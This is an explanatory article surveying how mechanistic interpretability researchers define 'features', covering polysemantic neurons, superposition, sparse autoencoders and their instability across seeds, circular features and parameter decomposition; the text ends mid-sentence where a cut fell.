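# What is a "feature" in mechanistic interpretability?

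## What do researchers mean by "feature", and is it just a concept that people recognise?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers break a network into parts, work out what each part does, and check their explanation by changing the parts and seeing what happens to the output. They usually call these parts features, but disagree about what a feature is.

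A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies and adds them according to fixed numbers called weights, and passes on a new list. Many layers also apply a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit of such a layer is called a neuron and outputs one number. The numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input are its activations.

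A layer of 500 neurons produces a list of 500 activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. This activation space contains every possible list of activations at one place in the network. A direction in the space is a fixed vector, and researchers often interpret how far an activation extends along it as a strength. Each neuron has a direction along its own axis, but most directions mix many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only at places in a network where something in the design, usually the nonlinear function, makes the axes special. Elsewhere, one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's behavior, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

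### Neurons with several meanings

The neuron is the obvious first candidate for a part of a network with a single function, and some neurons fit that description well. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited the neuron, it stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation responded instead. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and the copy behaved much like the original.

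The same network contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. To check whether these things had a subtle property in common, such as a shape that headlights share with eyes, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron. The images showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no such shared property.

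Neurons with several meanings are hard to analyse mainly because of their connections. If a neuron for wheels feeds a neuron for cars, the weight between them shows that the network treats wheels as evidence of a car. If each neuron has five meanings, that one weight stands for 25 possible links, and an analyst cannot consider them individually. Elhage and colleagues reported that neurons with a single clear meaning seemed rare in large language models. Researchers therefore looked for another unit, often guided by the theory of superposition, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Work on single neurons in 2026 has reopened the question of how poorly neurons work as units of analysis.

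### Property, representation and tool output

Suppose a language model is processing a page of Arabic. One researcher might use "feature" to mean the fact that the text is in Arabic, which is a property of the input. Another might mean the pattern of activations inside the model that represents that fact. A third might mean a numbered entry in an analysis tool's output, one that is active on Arabic text.

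In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind to explain part of the confusion. The content of a representation is what it stands for outside the system, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the content, such as a neuron or a direction. Which contents a network represents and what its vehicles look like are separate research questions, and evidence about one may not bear on the other.

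Researchers easily switch between using "feature" for something inside the network and for the property it represents. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah suggests thinking of a feature as a neuron and, a moment later, as "some kind of articulable property of the input". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode. A few papers use separate terms for these senses. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), the feature is the pattern in the input, the "feature vector" gives the direction and strength with which a layer encodes it, and the "feature activation" measures how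 strongly the pattern is present in a given input.

The tool is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use "feature" for one of these entries. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer "latent" because "feature" already refers to too many things. The neutral word is also useful because an entry need not match anything that the network uses. Researchers often label an entry by having a language model describe when it is active, then scoring how well the description predicts its activity on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to evidence that such scores can be high even for random structure.

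Joshi and colleagues also count four internal objects called features: single neurons, directions, dictionary entries, and the nodes of a circuit, meaning a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. Lawrence Chan, who used to work in the field, describes how the word's use varies with context in *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*. When asked for a definition, people tend to say that features are the computational primitives of the algorithm that the network implements, like the variables one might recover from a program's compiled code. Chan writes that in practice they mean a salient property of the input that the network represents in a form researchers can manipulate with sensible effects. In theoretical work, they often just assume that features exist.

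Researchers define "feature" in three ways. The first definition is a concept, meaning a property of the input that a person can recognise and name, so whether something counts as a feature depends on what it represents. The second is a direction in activation space, so what counts depends on the geometry of the network's activations. The third is a unit of the network's own computation, so what counts depends on what the unit does, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

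### Three working definitions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted a word for all the interpretable properties that people had found neurons and directions responding to. They found it hard to write a satisfactory definition, and offered three working definitions with objections to each.

The most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. A function here is any rule that assigns a number to each input, such as "how much cat is in this picture". The sum of that number and "how much car is in this picture" also qualifies, as does the difference. To Elhage and colleagues, cat and car are features, whereas cat + car and cat − car look like mixtures of features, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. There is no mathematical basis for the distinction either, since anyone who has the sum and the difference can recover the two originals, so both pairs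 carry the same information. The definition would also make neuron 4e:55 unremarkable, because its response to cats and cars is a function of the image like any other. Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition that captures how certain functions seem basic for reasoning about the data and appear reliably across networks.

Under a stricter definition, features are the human-understandable concepts present in the input. This fits all the examples that had motivated the word, but it excludes anything people can't yet understand. If AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has discovered a chemical structure that matters for folding, that structure still seems to be a feature even if no chemist can yet make sense of it.

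The remaining proposal defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear repeatedly in vision networks. Cat faces qualify if a larger InceptionV1 would dedicate a neuron to them. The proposal is attractive because it can exclude cat + car without relying on what people understand. Elhage and colleagues admit that it is "slightly circular", since it uses what a neuron in a larger network would represent to decide what a neuron in a real network ought to represent. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, adds that the definition makes sense only if such properties of the input really exist and a large enough network would devote a single unit to each. The definition is also hard to test in practice, because it doesn't specify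 how large "sufficiently large" is, so a failure to find the expected neuron can always mean that the network was too small.

Elhage and colleagues preferred this last definition and wrote their paper with it in mind, but they said they were not very attached to it and that it was probably important not to settle on a definition too early. They could wait because they fed the features into small networks as inputs, and so knew from the start what the features were. Researchers studying a real language model don't know its features in advance. In January 2025, Sharkey and twenty-eight colleagues still found satisfying formal definitions elusive, though they added that even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

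### The concept definition in its causal form

Applied work still defines features by human understanding despite the AlphaFold objection, and the definition has become more exact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, first defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. "Financial institution" is an example. Readers need the rest of the sentence to tell whether "bank" expresses this concept, but the concept is the same wherever it appears. A feature associated with a concept is then a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface, whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and is causally relevant to it, so strengthening or suppressing the structure should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. An ideal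 neuron for "blue" would be strongly active at the word "blue" and nearly inactive elsewhere, and increasing its activation would shift the model's output towards blue things.

Ronge and colleagues adopt a similar two-part test from Freiesleben, who illustrates it with arithmetic. A part of a network represents addition if it is active each time the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to do sums it could do before.

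Research on probes shows why the definition has a causal half. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, can identify a word's part of speech with more than 97% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues compare that figure with two other findings. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that comparable probes also reach high accuracy on random labels, so a good score may be due in large part to the probe's own capacity to memorise. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information that part-of-speech probes rely on from BERT's activations, and the model predicted words almost as well as before. Under a purely predictive definition, BERT would still have a noun feature, even though it apparently made little use of the part-of-speech information in its activations.

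The causal form has other advantages. It distinguishes the feature, which is a structure in the network, from the concept that the structure represents. It does not require features to be neurons or straight directions. It also suits the questions people bring to a network, such as whether a model detects that a request is harmful and how it would behave if it did not.

The test is hard to apply in practice. Ronge and colleagues repeated some of the AI company Anthropic's best-known work on features, using openly available sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They could find features and use them to change the model's output, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context, and they had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. Other researchers have found a direction that can be used to move a language model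 towards or away from refusing requests. This passes the test, but Barez and colleagues caution that it does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

### Concepts that people lack

Barez and colleagues allow for concepts with no natural human description, but they also use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. These two statements conflict in the AlphaFold case, and how much this matters depends on how much a network's concepts differ from human ones.

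Some features are merely unexpected. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other. Nobody had predicted these high-low frequency detectors, but in retrospect their use is easy to see, because they help to find the boundary of an object against a blurred background. People can also learn concepts from a network. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues (2023) in which concepts from a chess-playing network helped grandmasters improve. A defender of the concept definition can therefore fairly say that "concepts people recognise" should include those they could come to recognise.

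That reply is less convincing for a case that Sharkey and colleagues describe. A small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. People would add and then carry, but the network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internal workings. People already had the concepts needed to describe the strategy, but no one would have arrived at it by listing the concepts people use for the task. The reply is even less convincing for Smith's example. A program that repeats a procedure may keep a counter to count the repetitions, and a network might do the same. The counter would have a definite role but match nothing in the input or output, so one could understand it only by understanding the procedure.

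One can widen "concept" to include all of these, as Barez and colleagues do in their formal definition. Some fact about the network, rather than human recognition, must then determine what the units are.

### Who is counting

It is unclear how to count familiar concepts. Smith asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". Both concepts are distinct and reusable, so both meet the survey's criteria.

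Chan gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes. It could be described as having two features, colour and shape, or equally as having four, one for each kind of object. If researchers have examined it on only twenty pictures, twenty features, one per picture, would describe their observations just as well. Intervening on the activations does not obviously settle whether there are two features or four. If directions combine by addition, pushing the activations towards "red egg" may be the same as pushing them towards "red" and "egg" together.

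Williams and colleagues doubt that there has to be one right count. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and a network may likewise allow several decompositions that suit different purposes. Chan also thinks the four-way division can be useful, for example for testing a system one class of input at a time. If they are right, it does little harm that the count depends on who is counting, as long as researchers say which count they are using. This dependence is still awkward for anyone who wants to say how many features a network has.

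### Looking for given concepts, or for what the network uses

The choice of definition also affects where research starts. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In concept-based interpretability, researchers propose concepts that the network might use and look for parts that correspond to them. In reverse engineering, they first split the network into parts, then form and test hypotheses about what each part does.

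Starting from concepts is quicker when researchers already have a specific question. But a probe needs labelled examples, and people can label only what they have defined fairly precisely, so probing finds concepts that researchers were already looking for. Sharkey and colleagues also stress that a probe detects correlations, and they suggest treating its results as hypotheses to confirm with causal experiments.

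Causal experiments only partly solve this problem. As evidence that networks and people solve tasks differently, Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A researcher looking for a fish feature in such a network could well find a structure that tracks fingers. In ordinary photographs of catches, that structure would predict the presence of fish, and altering it would change how readily the network answers "fish", so it would meet both parts of the causal definition. To expose the mistake, the researcher would need pictures that show one without the other, such as a fish in open water or a pair of empty hands. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about text, where researchers can test whether a network treats sentiment and topic separately only if one sometimes changes without the other.

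Reverse engineering is less prone to this error because it does not start from a named concept such as "fish". However, it still has to divide the network into parts before anyone has named them. Sharkey and colleagues judge that the divisions built into the architecture do not work for this, whether they are neurons, attention heads (which move information between positions in a text) or whole layers.

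## Is a feature a sparse direction in activation space?

Researchers can also define features by the geometry of a network's activations, which lets them divide a network before they have names for its parts. Under this definition a feature is a direction, and each activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, multiplied by the features' current strengths. If h is the list of activations at one place in the network, then

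h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where W₁ is the vector for feature 1 and x₁ is that feature's strength on the current input. The features are sparse if most of these strengths are zero on any one input.

The claim that networks represent features in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. It allows features to be complicated functions of the input. A network may need many nonlinear layers to detect that a text is about cats, as long as it then represents the result by adding some amount of a fixed "cat" vector. Elhage and colleagues argue that this format suits neural networks. A neuron first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a direction in one step, which it could not do if the information were stored nonlinearly. They also cite older findings on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the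 vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

### Superposition in a plane

A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. Many more fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, and the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a model uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between features.

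Three features in a plane are enough to show the effect. Features A, B and C each have a vector of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. The dot product of the activation with a feature's vector gives a reading of that feature's strength. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. A ReLU then replaces any negative readings with zero.

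| Active features, each at strength 1 | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly. When two features are active, it recovers each at half its true strength. When three are active, they cancel out, and the network cannot distinguish this from no active features. The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present independently in 5% of inputs, about 95% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each is present in half of inputs, that share falls to 43%.

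Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network given dense data stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without a ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

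These experiments show that a network will use superposition if its data contain sparse features. But Elhage and colleagues supplied those features, so the experiments can't show that a language model has such a set of features, or which features would be in it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a language model does store sparse features as directions, it might be possible to recover them from its activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do this with an encoder and a decoder. For each latent i in its dictionary, the encoder computes a strength from the activation h, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion:

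fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Here eᵢ and dᵢ are the encoder and decoder vectors of latent i, bᵢ and c are learned constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average, over many activations, of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by the constant λ, that favours few and weak active latents. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors. A common variant, the TopK SAE, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest strengths. Neither version accounts for how the network later uses the activations.

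In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable. They chose a fairly weak method partly because a stronger algorithm might find directions in the activations that the network itself cannot access.

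Before this, Bricken and colleagues had tried to build networks without superposition by training them so that only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still had several meanings. To explain why, they consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is active in only one situation, the network predicts that word perfectly and otherwise gives equal probability to the other three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82). If the neuron is active in two situations, the network always gives equal probability to two words, and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, so finding neurons with several meanings does not prove that a network uses superposition.

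The following year, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Their training data came from halfway through the model, in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. On a typical token, meaning a word or piece of a word, fewer than 300 latents were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on activations from text. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active.

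The meaning of "feature" changed over these papers. Elhage and colleagues used it for properties of the input that a network represents. Bricken and colleagues used it both for the basic directions that make up activations and for the directions their SAE had learned, while taking no position on whether networks are really composed of features. Templeton and colleagues call the units of the SAE's hidden layer "features". Their "34 million features" is therefore the size of a dictionary, which they chose before training, and 65% of those units were inactive. Calling a unit a feature in this sense leaves open whether it is a feature of Claude.

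### Splitting and absorption

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that for latents to be the network's own basic units, the set would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). A larger dictionary should then add features that a smaller one lacked without changing the rest.

Latents often split as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Such splitting may be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l, and pointed out that the pair may be as useful as a single latent.

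Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious problem, in which a specific latent absorbs a general one. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed inactive on the word "short". A latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

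The sparsity penalty causes this. "Short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with clean latents for the word and for its first letter needs two active latents to represent it, whereas a dictionary with absorption needs only one and reconstructs the activation equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features at right angles to one another. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature became inactive whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption makes a latent an unreliable detector, which is a problem for monitoring a model for deception. But it is weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because the features in the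 artificial case were directions and the SAE still failed to recover them correctly.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" with no counterpart in an SAE with 768. To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first. It rebuilt 49,152 latents from 2,304 pieces, using about four pieces per latent. The pieces of the Albert Einstein latent included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

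They again attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents, one per combination, needs only one active latent for each picture. However, breaking the 49,152 latents into pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in their directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent may not come from the pieces.

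### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The share was 42% in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% in SAEs with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single training run misses some interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude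 that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

Later work suggests that the unshared latents matter less than one would expect from how many there are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder vectors. About half the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. Removing latents from the unstable group did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many as they did from the stable group.

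Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differed. In a test with 100 artificial features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from any seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the result as a sign that the stable unit of explanation may lie at a higher level than the individual latent.

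Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was nearly as good with 5 million. More data does not remove the disagreement entirely, since the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens.

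Both groups found that SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, though Gerasimov and colleagues also found that these SAEs reconstructed activations less well. Agreement between runs therefore depends partly on the SAE's design, so high agreement doesn't by itself show that the latents are the network's own features.

### Random networks and random directions

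A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method for finding learned features should give poor results on it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, a language model's descriptions of the latents scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially for the larger models.

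Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that the SAEs described the random networks correctly, since words and topics are sparse in text and a random network can pass that structure on without learning anything. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Latents in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights, the share of latents that reappeared across seeds fell sharply. The results from random networks are therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against the latents of trained networks.

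Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In some versions they fixed the encoder or decoder vectors at random values. In another, they trained the decoder vectors but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The decoder vectors in that version are only partly random, since a vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the network's features.

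### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that networks have one basic set of directions. They assume that activations are exact sums of at most K active features from some dictionary, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations of features well. Under further conditions on the directions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer active entries at a time. Any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many active entries.

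They explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree in a field, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better across a wide range of scenes.

The proof assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it can't support the hypothesis, but it does lead to predictions. An SAE too small to hold every feature should find the most common ones first, and larger SAEs should keep them. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared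 with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most.

A test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 artificial features is consistent with this. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

The theory may also explain splitting. In one of the embedding models, the latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. This suggests that some splitting comes from too strict a limit on active latents and is weak evidence about the network.

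Peng and colleagues disagree with Leask and colleagues about which latents are basic. Leask and colleagues built the latents of a large dictionary out of pieces resembling the latents of a small one, and concluded that the large dictionary's latents were compounds. Peng and colleagues did the reverse, splitting a small dictionary's latent that responded to both mathematical transforms and the *Transformers* films into latents from a large dictionary. Being able to write one dictionary in terms of another does not show which is more basic, just as cat and car can be recovered from their sum and difference. It is better evidence that some directions persist across dictionary sizes, but this was found in embedding models and may not hold for the activations inside a text-generating model.

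### Features with more than one dimension

The features described so far each have one direction and one strength, which doesn't suit the days of the week well. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two days are as far apart as possible, although Monday follows Sunday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days and the months in order around circles. They found the circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and looking at the part of the activations that each group reconstructed.

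Two directions are enough to describe the plane a circle lies in, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for when two dimensions form a single feature. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude are independent, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, never occur together. A circle of days can't be separated in either way, because a day's horizontal position carries information about its vertical position, and most days need both. When they altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also found evidence that the models use these circles to solve problems such as which day comes two days after Saturday.

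Such features would help explain why SAEs disagree. An SAE could describe the circle with two latents, but both would usually have to be active. The sparsity penalty favours many latents spaced around the circle, so that one is close to any given day. No particular number or placement is correct, and a larger dictionary or a different seed may well produce a different set. Paulo and Belrose suggest this as a possible cause of their results. This explanation also fits the finding that unstable latents share a region of activation space, although Gerasimov and colleagues did not show that circles or similar shapes fill that region.

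Chris Olah responded to an earlier version of Engels and colleagues' work in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He wrote that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two separate claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense. He kept only the second, which requires that features combine by addition and that a feature become more intense by scaling, so that a stronger "Tuesday" is a longer vector in the same direction. A circle can meet both requirements if the angle gives the day and the distance from the centre gives the intensity. Engels and colleagues saw roughly this in GPT-2, where the days formed something closer to a cone than a flat circle, and they agree that their features are linear in Olah's sense.

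Olah considers this the more important claim, because most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions but would have to start again if features did not add and scale. The revision makes features harder to count. Each point on the circle defines a direction with a fixed meaning, so counting every direction as a feature would give infinitely many features for the days of the week. Olah suggests that calling the circle one feature is more natural if the points between the days also have meaning, for example if the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found that the circle in Mistral 7B follows a continuous notion of time, which favours counting it as one feature.

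## Is a feature a unit of the network's own computation?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only from activations, but the network computes with its weights and nonlinear functions. Sharkey and colleagues object that the directions an SAE finds interact with the network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms. Under the third definition, researchers therefore have to show that the network uses a unit in its computation, not just that the unit can be found in the activations.

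In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of activation space, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. They think methods that decompose one activation space at a time are likely to find features of the activations. These can differ from the model's features because activations inherit structure from the data. If the texts a network processes usually mention thunder together with lightning, its activations will probably reflect the pairing even if no later layer uses it. Heap and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results on random networks.

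The choice of SAE training data matters for trained networks too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations did. A model's mechanisms do not change when a researcher trains the SAE on different text, so at least one of these SAEs captured them incompletely.

In the comments on Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay, one reader argued that researchers could tell from the activations alone when a space divides into independent parts. Someone replied that this wouldn't show whether the model treats the parts separately, but agreed that the essay's argument isn't conclusive. Causal experiments test what later layers do with an activation, but several different sets of units may pass these tests.

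### Two features, four or twenty

Chan's network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes also shows how an SAE could miss the units that a network uses. Suppose that one layer represents the object's colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to choose a word. Two features then seem to be the right answer, and researchers who had set the weights by hand would know that they were. An SAE might still learn four latents, one per kind of object. The network may also represent minor clues, such as that furry objects tend to be blue eggs and translucent ones blue cubes. These clues can push the activations out of the plane that colour and shape span, so two latents no longer reconstruct the activations well. Four latents do better, and only one has to be active per picture. A wide enough SAE could even give each of the twenty pictures its own latent.

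All three descriptions fit the twenty pictures, but they can predict different results for new ones. A network that computes colour separately would probably still register a red pyramid as red, whereas a list of four kinds of object has no entry for red pyramids.

Chan concludes that features lie on a spectrum from single memorised inputs, through classes of input that the network treats alike, to the true primitives of its computation. Single inputs may be the right units for facts that a network has memorised, such as celebrities' birth dates.

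The true primitives can be hard to find even in a tiny network. Chan and collaborators studied the network that does modular addition with Fourier transforms. They ran every possible input through its layer of neurons and concluded that the layer multiplied sines and cosines together, but they did not explain how. Chan later suggested that the neurons approximated two squares with straight-line pieces and subtracted one from the other, which gives a product because

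xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

Further work showed that the neurons were approximating a trigonometric integral, so "multiplication" had correctly described the layer's results but not the steps that produced them. To Chan's knowledge, the only features that researchers can definitively call true primitives come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a network's weights. Braun and colleagues introduced the version described here in 2025, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) followed with a more scalable method. Both split the weights into parameter components that add up to the original weights. The aim is to use as few components as possible for any one input and to make each component as simple as possible. Part of the aim is also to redefine "feature" in terms of mechanisms.

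The 2025 methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that acted on features in superposition, had several dimensions or did not correspond to any neuron or attention head. Researchers also used the approach to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task. They also applied it to a single layer of GPT-2.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Most of them work at Goodfire or MATS, an interpretability company and a research training programme. Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

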